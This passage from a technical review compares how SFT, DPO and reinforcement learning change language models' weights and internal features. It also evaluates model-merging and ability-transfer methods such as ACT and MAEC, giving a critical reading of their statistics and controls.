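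Researchers first tested other explanations for why so many weights stay unchanged. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with two standard restraints, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a cap on the size of each update, and 68.8% without them. Training length affected the share of unchanged weights early in a run but had less effect later. After more than 8,000 steps of GRPO, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

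The source of the answers made a much larger difference. SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, and an iterative version left 69.4% unchanged. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Whether updates were sparse or dense therefore followed the data more closely than the training objective.

The explanation is plausible, but the public models in the comparison also differ in learning rate and training length. AdamW is another complication because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If answers to which the model already assigns high probability produce small but consistent gradients, the weights can still move at close to the full learning rate. Training on the model's own answers and on a teacher's answers, with the same learning rate and number of steps, would separate the effect of the answers' source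 from the effects of those settings.

### The same problems with SFT and reinforcement learning

Other studies have held more of the recipe fixed. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and reinforcement learning versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems, adjusting all the weights. The source of the answers still differed, because SFT learned from a teacher's full solutions while reinforcement learning received only a score for the model's final answer.

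The training covered only mathematics, but it affected other subjects too. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5% before training, 51.8% after SFT and 89.5% after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, it scored 26.0% before training, 68.4% after SFT and 77.0% after reinforcement learning.

To compare the models internally, Shi and colleagues used crosscoders. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes two models' activations with one shared list of features. Each feature $k$ has a separate direction in each model, and the lengths of these directions indicate which model uses the feature more:

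$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}$$

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. If the direction has length 4 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the base model, the score is 0.8.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, which the fine-tuned model had largely stopped using. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. A crosscoder covering all three models showed the same contrast, as did a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that these SFT recipes changed the models' representations more than reinforcement learning did, though not necessarily because of the training objective.

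Shi and colleagues also trained a crosscoder at five points during training and compared the 50 most distinctive features at each. The lists overlapped heavily with SFT, but with reinforcement learning, consecutive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. Shi and colleagues interpret this low overlap as continued reorganization, much as Park and colleagues interpret changing heads under GRPO.

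The lists may change simply because small errors reorder features with similar scores. Reinforcement learning produces few distinctive features, so many of its top 50 probably score about the same. Shi and colleagues also point out that two separately trained crosscoders may number their features differently, which makes it hard to follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint would show how much the lists vary when the model hasn't changed.

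To find features behind the gains outside mathematics, the researchers took questions that the reinforcement learning model got right and the base model got wrong. They found 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model that were more active after training on all five non-mathematical tests. Setting these features to zero made the trained models miss 14% to 46% of the questions. Amplifying them let the base models solve 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions.

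The choice of questions makes both effects look larger, because the base model starts with none of them right and the trained model with all of them right. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so a disturbance that made a model guess among four options would raise the base model's score to 25% and lower the trained model's to the same level. Only some of the results are clearly better than guessing. Amplifying random features by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features.

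### Different gains from the same heads

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) examines whether several recipes improve context grounding, the ability to follow a prompt that contradicts what the model has memorized, through the same heads. Gupta and Gupta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with nine recipes: five versions of GRPO, three of SFT, and DPO. On 1,089 facts that the original model knew, the original model followed a contradictory prompt 55.8% of the time, counting only replies that gave either the prompt's answer or the memorized one.

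The best-tested recipes, with four runs each, had very different effects. On average, ordinary GRPO raised the rate by 0.6 points, SFT on a mixture of prompts including conflicts raised it by 4.7, and DPO raised it by 9.2. GRPO still raised the model's score on the question-answering task it was trained for by 12 points.

Gupta and Gupta switched off each of the 336 heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most for grounding. They repeated this for six of the recipes, and each trained model shared at least seven of its top eight heads with the original model. None of these heads were among the top eight for a control task, recalling facts without a contradictory prompt. Removing the grounding heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 6.76 on the grounding task but by only 0.35 on recall, so the heads are fairly specific to grounding.

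This agrees with the entity-tracking study, where the same heads performed the task before and after fine-tuning. It also shows that how much a model improved can't be inferred from how similar the locations are. Ordinary GRPO shared all eight heads with the original model and barely improved grounding, whereas DPO shared seven and improved it most.

They also took the original model's average activations when it followed the prompt and subtracted its average activations when it followed its memory, which gave a direction. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model's activations lowered the share of facts on which it followed the prompt to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random direction of the same length. Adding it to the original model recovered 35% of DPO's gain at a strength that passed their checks for side effects. The direction barely turned during DPO training, even as grounding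 improved. These tests suggest that DPO mostly strengthened a mechanism the model already had.

The study's starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the mechanism may not come from pretraining. The recipes also differ in data and amount of training. Comparing them can test whether they rely on the same heads, but it can't show that DPO's objective makes it work better than GRPO. Choosing between information in the prompt and information in memory is also much simpler than solving a long mathematics problem, and training on the harder task may be more likely to build a new mechanism.

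### How different are two runs of the same recipe?

A difference between two recipes means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this for Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to call software functions. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in layers 14 and 22, linked features that were strongly active on the same ordinary texts, and kept the 10,000 strongest links in each model.

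Converted to the number of links that differ out of 10,000, their results are:

| Training | Two runs compared | A run compared with the base |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 175–194 | 294–317 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 154–170 | 161–181 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 180–201 | 172–197 |

The SFT models are clearly further from the base than from one another, and a second experiment with SFT on Llama 3.1 8B gave the same result. The DPO models are about as far from the base as from one another, and so are the GRPO models, although GRPO improved their accuracy on the task. A researcher who compared just one GRPO model with the base could report nearly 200 changed links as the effect of reinforcement learning, without knowing that a new random seed changes as many.

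Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that nothing changed, because the runs share some of their changes. If each run had changed a separate set of links, two runs would differ from each other by about twice as much as either differs from the base. The distances are instead equal, which means that about half of the changes are the same in both runs. Some of that agreement may come from weak links near the cutoff, which are easy to displace in any run, but some could be a real effect.

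They also prove a limit on how much certainty repeated runs can give. Suppose fine-tuning changed the links no more than a new seed does, so that the base could pass for one more run. With $k$ runs plus the base, any of the $k+1$ models could be the odd one out by chance. The probability that the base is the odd one out is then at most

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four runs, the lowest possible chance probability is 1 in 5, however large the effect, and reaching the usual 5% threshold takes 19 runs. Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. If all four runs of one recipe are further from the base than all four runs of another, the chance probability is at most 1 in 35. The SFT and DPO runs met this condition, but SFT used ten times the learning rate, so the difference can't be attributed to the objective alone.

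Recalculating the links on a different type of graphics processor changed about as many of them as using a new random seed did. When Chen and colleagues used the same type of processor throughout, DPO no longer appeared to move further from its own runs with more training.

### A design that would isolate the recipe

The studies so far often change the training objective, the source of the answers and the learning rate together. To separate them, a researcher could train one base model on one set of English mathematics problems with three recipes:

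| Recipe | Who writes the answers | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | A stronger model | Imitate the answer |
| SFT on its own correct answers | The model being trained | Imitate the answer |
| GRPO | The model being trained | Raise above-average answers |

Comparing the first two recipes would show how the source of the answers matters. Comparing the last two would nearly isolate the effect of the objective, if SFT drew new answers from the model throughout training, as GRPO does. Running each recipe at two learning rates, with four random seeds per rate, would take 24 runs, which is practical for a model with one or two billion weights. All runs should use the same optimizer and number of steps, and either full training or LoRA throughout.

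The measurements would then go as follows:

1. Save the weights in a 32-bit format and count the changed ones at several tolerances.
2. Run every model on the same text, including new mathematics problems and some ordinary writing.
3. Rank the channels by weight change and by activation difference from the base.
4. Compare the masks from two seeds of one recipe with the masks from two different recipes.
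5. Switch off the selected units, and copy them into the base model, with random units of the same type as a control.
6. Repeat the comparison at checkpoints where the recipes have reached the same accuracy, because a recipe that taught the model more may also have changed more of it.

If masks from different recipes overlap as much as masks from different seeds, the recipe has no detectable effect on the location. If they overlap less, the intervention tests would show whether the ability itself depends on different units or training just left different side effects.

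The same models could also show how SFT and reinforcement learning differ in transfer to low-resource languages. In tests by Shi and colleagues, SFT on mathematics damaged some abilities outside the training data, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved them. If all the training text is in English, SFT might also damage a model's Swahili or Telugu. A researcher could test the 24 models on MGSM in those languages and on ordinary reading comprehension. If SFT on a teacher's answers lowered both scores but SFT on the model's own answers didn't, the source of the answers would be the likely cause. If only GRPO preserved both scores, the objective would be the better explanation.

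## Using a located ability to repair or combine models

Training a model for one subject often damages its other abilities. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, beats the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at English and Chinese mathematics but scores about half as well on science questions in nine other languages. A developer could retrain the math model on science, but if particular channels of the general model carry the lost ability, copying them into the math model might take less compute and do less harm to its mathematics. Copying channels could also combine several specialist models into one, as layer swapping does with whole layers.

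### Four ways to merge weights

Jin and colleagues compared ACT with three merging methods that don't locate an ability first. All three use task vectors, the differences between the weights of two related models.

Task arithmetic multiplies a task vector by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and adds the result to a model's weights. To combine several specialist models, a developer adds all their task vectors.

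TIES is a method for reducing conflicts between task vectors. It keeps only the largest changes in each vector, checks for each weight whether the positive or the negative changes are larger in total, and averages the changes with that sign. If three specialists changed a weight by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, TIES would use 0.4, the average of the two positive changes.

DARE randomly deletes some of the changes and scales up the rest to compensate. If it keeps one change in ten, it multiplies each remaining change by ten.

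ACT also adds a task vector, but only in the channels it has selected by activation difference:

$$\theta_i^{\text{merged}} = \theta_i^{\text{target}} + \sum_m \lambda_m \left(\theta_i^{(m)} - \theta_i^{\text{target}}\right)\mathbf{1}\!\left(i \in \mathcal{M}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{target}}$ is the row of weights for channel $i$ in the model that receives the ability, and $\theta_i^{(m)}$ is the same row in donor model $m$. The last factor is 1 if the channel is in the mask for that donor and 0 otherwise. When several masks come from one donor, ACT joins them first, so it adds the donor's changes only once. Grafting is the case where $\lambda$ is 1 and the target is the base model.

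Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the mask contains the first of two rows:

| Row | Target | Donor | In the mask | After ACT | After task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | Yes | (1.4, 2.8) | (1.4, 2.8) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (5, 0) | No | (3, 1) | (3.8, 0.6) |

ACT moves the first row 40% of the way to the donor and leaves the second alone, while task arithmetic moves both.

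### Repairing the mathematical model

Jin and colleagues tried to restore the mathematical model's science ability in the nine languages other than English and Chinese, using the general model as the donor. They used the combined top-1% science masks for those languages, covering 4.73% of the weights. With $\lambda$ set to 0.4, the transfer partly reversed the mathematical training in those channels.

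In a second version, they followed the transfer with a short round of SFT on all the weights. The training set was the 33,000 mathematics and science problems from their activation study. They gave the other merged models the same training. The table shows average accuracy, in percent:

| Model | Mathematics, two languages | Science, nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.0 | 25.5 |
| Mathematical model | 88.2 | 12.3 |
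| Task arithmetic | 87.6 | 13.4 |
| TIES | 88.4 | 13.0 |
| DARE | 88.6 | 13.2 |
| ACT | 87.4 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 81.2 | 16.7 |
| Task arithmetic, then fine-tuning | 84.0 | 17.1 |
| TIES, then fine-tuning | 82.0 | 15.7 |
| DARE, then fine-tuning | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| ACT, then fine-tuning | 85.0 | 19.2 |

Without fine-tuning, ACT raised the average science score by 3.7 points, with gains in every language. The mathematics score fell by 0.8 points, a net loss of four correct answers out of 500.

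Jin and colleagues also changed the transfer settings for the fine-tuned ACT model, using top-9% masks, which together covered 11.35% of the weights, and raising $\lambda$ to 0.7. The rise from 16.0% to 19.2% therefore reflects more copying as well as the fine-tuning.

ACT with fine-tuning scored 2.5 points higher than fine-tuning alone in science and 3.8 points higher in mathematics. Telugu and Bengali account for 71% of the total science advantage. The science score in Telugu was 21.4% with the transfer and 11.4% without it, and in Bengali it was 18.1% with and 12.1% without. Scores in Japanese, Thai and Vietnamese were slightly lower with the transfer.

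Jin and colleagues searched nine values of $\lambda$ and nearly 30 mask sizes, or about 250 combinations. If they chose the best one by its score on the test questions, the reported gains are probably too high.

The comparison also lacks a random mask with the same number of channels. DARE comes closest because it selects changes at random, but it also scales them up. When it kept only 1% of the changes, it multiplied them by 100 and badly damaged the model. Copying random channels at the same $\lambda$ without rescaling would test whether the choice of channels matters.

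### The science scores are at or below chance

The science test is the BenchMAX version of GPQA, on which random guessing scores 25%. Huang and colleagues translated the full question set, not the 198-question Diamond subset that many evaluations use. The questions are very hard. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports 65% accuracy for people who have or are studying for a doctorate in the subject, and 34% for skilled people from other fields with web access.

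Every repaired model scored below chance on average, and the donor's 25.5% is about what guessing would give. In a single language, a model that guessed on every question would usually score between 21% and 29%. The donor scored clearly above that range only in Vietnamese, at 30.6%. These scores are therefore poor evidence that the donor had much science ability to transfer.

If none of the models knew any science and each guessed whenever it gave a readable answer, the mathematical model's score of 12.3% would mean that 49% of its answers were readable. The share would be 64% after ACT, 77% after ACT with fine-tuning, and about 100% for the general model. The whole improvement could therefore come from more readable answers.

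Independent evidence gives some reason to suspect that answers are missing. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models with seven or eight billion weights tended to repeat tokens when reasoning in languages other than English, and a model stuck in repetition may never reach an answer. In Jin and colleagues' results, fine-tuning on problems that included Swahili science lowered the Swahili science score from 15.4% to 8.0%. A change in how the model ends its replies would explain this drop more easily than a loss of scientific knowledge.

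The transfer may still have moved more than an answer format. A donor that answered 80% of the questions and got 32% of those right would also score about 25.5%. Jin and colleagues could settle this by reporting how many replies contained an answer and what share of those answers were correct. A better test would use easier science questions, on which the general model scores well above chance.

### Merging three specialists

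Jin and colleagues also used ACT to combine three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-13B: WizardMath for mathematics, Tulu-2-DPO for science and WizardLM for code. They added the selected channels of each to the base model with $\lambda$ at 0.6 and did no further training. The scores on English tests, in percent, were:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 63.6 | 24.1 | 12.2 | 33.3 |
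| Tulu-2-DPO | 34.0 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| WizardLM | 55.2 | 23.4 | 36.6 | 38.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 68.4 | 24.6 | 31.7 | 41.6 |
| TIES | 66.4 | 25.0 | 31.7 | 41.0 |
| DARE | 68.4 | 25.4 | 31.1 | 41.6 |
| ACT | 66.8 | 24.3 | 34.2 | 41.8 |

ACT has the highest average, 0.2 points above task arithmetic. The percentages match tests with 250 mathematics, 448 science and 164 code problems. At those sizes, ACT solved four more code problems than task arithmetic, but four fewer mathematics problems and one fewer science problem. It solved one fewer problem in total, and its average is higher only because each problem counts for more on the smaller code test.

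This is weak evidence for localization because each mask kept the top 90% of channels, so ACT was close to task arithmetic with a tenth of the channels left out. If each ability were in a small set of channels, a much smaller mask should have worked.

Merging produced one model that is good at both mathematics and code, which none of the specialists was. But it lost some strength in science and code, where ACT scores below the best specialists. Sending each question to the right specialist would average 42.8%, but would require storing three models.

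Jin and colleagues suggest that all four methods work well here because light fine-tuning leaves the models similar to one another. The two Qwen models differed much more from each other, and the simpler methods recovered almost no science ability there.

### Extracting mathematics from English text

ACT needs a donor that already has the ability in the language concerned. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Combining Abilities For Building Multi-lingual Ability-enhanced Large Language Models*, tried to do without one. Their method, MAEC, learns mathematics from English text and combines it with what the model learns from ordinary text in other languages. They applied it to LLaMA-3 8B as follows:

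1. Train the model briefly on English mathematical text and select the weights that change most. Do the same with ordinary English text.
2. Return to the original model and train two copies, changing only selected weights. One copy gets mathematical and ordinary text, and the other gets only ordinary text.
3. Subtract the second copy's changes from the first's, to remove what the model learned about English.
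4. Use ordinary text in each language to build a task vector for the languages.
5. Compare the mathematics vector with the language vector in each weight matrix, and keep the mathematics vector only in the matrices where the two are least similar.
6. Add the language vector to the whole model and the mathematics vector to the selected matrices.

If $\Theta_0$ stands for the original weights, the subtraction in step 3 is

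$$R_{\text{math}} = \alpha\left(\Theta_{\text{math+English}} - \Theta_0\right) - \beta\left(\Theta_{\text{English}} - \Theta_0\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable. If a weight changed by 0.5 in the first copy and 0.2 in the second, and both factors are 1, the mathematics vector has 0.3 for that weight.

MAEC raised the average MGSM score in Spanish, Bengali and Telugu from 32.5% to 35.7%. Training all the weights on a mixture of multilingual text and English mathematics reached 34.3% and used 20 billion tokens, compared with MAEC's 12 billion. Out of 750 problems, MAEC solved 24 more than the original model and 11 more than the model with all its weights trained. On science questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, the average rose from 40.3% to 41.4%. These questions have four options, so the original model was already well above the 25% expected by chance, except in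 Telugu.

Some of MAEC's improvement may not come from transferred mathematics. Training all the weights on ordinary multilingual text without mathematics raised the Telugu MGSM score from 20.4% to 23.6%, while MAEC reached 25.2%. In Bengali, however, that training lowered the score slightly, and MAEC raised it by 3.6 points.

MAEC's clearest benefit was its lack of side effects. Ordinary continued pretraining on mathematical text lowered the MBPP programming score by 7.0 points, whereas MAEC raised it by 0.8. The method doesn't require locating the ability precisely, since its mathematics results stayed about the same when Chen, Zhou and colleagues kept anywhere from 60% to 80% of the matrices.

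### Training only the selected parts

A developer can also use an ability's location to decide which parts of a model to train. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, December 2025) introduced CCA, a method that looks for the attention heads and MLP neurons that favor correct reasoning and trains only those.

CCA begins by finding the token at which a solution goes wrong. For each problem, the model writes one solution by always choosing its most likely next token, then samples more solutions until one has the opposite result. If the first solution is right, the researchers take a wrong one and have the model finish longer and longer openings of it in its usual way. The pivotal token is the first one that turns the final answer from right to wrong.

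In one example, a model had to count the fourth-grade boys in school on a day when some pupils were absent. It correctly calculated that there were 29 boys, then wrote "6 girls were absent, but". It reached the right answer if the next word was "the" and a wrong one if it was "no".

In the second step, CCA learns a mask to find a small set of heads and neurons whose outputs, when doubled, raise the score of the right token relative to the wrong one. It then trains only these components, for up to 50 steps, to widen that gap.

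Prakash and colleagues tested CCA on GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 problem templates based on GSM8K and 50 versions of each with different details. They also ran CCA without the mask, so that training could change any component, and compared both with LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary solutions. The table gives accuracy before training and the gain from each method, in points:

| Model | Before | Components in the mask | CCA | CCA without the mask | LoRA |
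|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 0.17% | +7.4 | +6.8 | +4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 1.59% | +11.4 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 0.44% | +4.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 0.25% | +5.5 | +6.7 | +0.7 |

The mask made almost no difference to accuracy, which rose by an average of 7.2 points with it and 7.5 without it. It also did not generally protect other abilities, since changes on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness ranged from −0.6 to +2.0 points in both cases.

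Finding the right token mattered much more. When Prakash and colleagues used the first token at which the two solutions differed, the gains with a mask fell to between 2.6 and 4.1 points. With these tokens, the mask did prevent some damage in one model. Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA without the mask and 0.4 with it.

The masks are also less selective than their percentages suggest, because a model has far more MLP neurons than heads. The mask for Gemma-2-2B contained about 180 of the model's 208 query heads.

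The training problems came only from templates on which the model had scored below 80% (26 of the 100 for Gemma-2-9B), while the test covered all 100. The training templates had the most room for improvement, so much of the gain may come from them. Testing the trained models on new, equally hard templates would show how much of the gain comes from better mathematical reasoning in general.

### The best place to edit may be somewhere else

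These results fit an older objection to using location as a guide. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layer that seems to hold a fact is the best one to edit to change it. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly.

Hase and colleagues located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. It then restores the original activations in a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They edited the facts with ROME, which changes one MLP matrix to make the model give a new, false answer.

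Tracing barely helped predict which edits would work. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across edits, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and the layer alone explained much less of the variation in some of these tests. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share of variation explained.

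They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Tracing would then correctly show where the information passes through the model, but not where an edit would work best.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports a similar problem with attention heads. Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method that makes a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads. With the original shifts, heads chosen for how well they distinguished true from false answers worked much better than random ones. When they used training to find the best shift for each set, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

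Both studies concern narrow behaviors in older models. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether locating the components important for a task helps with fine-tuning, including on arithmetic. They trained Mistral-7B in three ways: changing all the weights, only 800 components that seemed important for the task, or 800 random components with the same balance of attention and MLP parts. Restricting the training improved arithmetic more than changing all the weights did, but training the located components worked no better than training the random ones.

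Their explanation is that the important components change during training, especially in the attention blocks. Relying on a location found beforehand can therefore freeze parts that the model would have come to need. When they located the components in a fine-tuned model and used them to retrain the original one, accuracy improved on arithmetic and on the task they wanted to preserve. This is encouraging for localization, but the developer has to fine-tune the model once to find the components and then again to use them.

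Another reply is that the localization method may be at fault. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing tends to find the parts of a model that extract a fact for the answer, whereas a lasting edit should target the parts that look the fact up. Such disputes are hard to judge without knowing where a fact is actually stored. *LACUNA* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers choose which weights will store some information before training the model on it.

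The objection applies less to copying than to training. An editing method can write new information into many places, but fine-tuning has already determined where the donor's weights changed, and copying the wrong rows should transfer little. ACT's success therefore depends on whether its masks include the rows with the relevant changes. A high activation difference doesn't guarantee this, since a channel's activations can differ even if its own weights haven't changed.

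### Checks before trusting a transfer

A developer can run most of these checks without any training:

- **Copy everything first.** With $\lambda$ at 1 and every channel in the mask, the target should score the same as the donor. If it doesn't, the models differ in something besides their weights. Jin and colleagues found that task arithmetic with a large $\lambda$ failed to reproduce the general model's performance. The different rotary bases of the two Qwen models are a likely cause.
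- **Make sure the donor has the ability.** It should score well above both chance and the target model.
- **Separate answering from being right.** Report the share of replies that contain an answer and the accuracy of those answers. On multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities of the four options avoids the problem of missing answers.
- **Copy random channels.** Take the same number from each matrix, use the same $\lambda$ and repeat the test with several random masks. A mask for an unrelated ability, such as code, is a harder control to beat.
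- **Try cheaper repairs.** These include a few worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on the same data without a transfer.
- **Use new questions for the final test.** Choose $\lambda$ and the mask size on one set of problems and report the score on another.
- **Test the abilities closest to the one transferred.** Repairing Arabic science could easily change Arabic mathematics, because their masks are so similar. Jin and colleagues checked mathematics only in English and Chinese, the two languages they had left out of the science masks.
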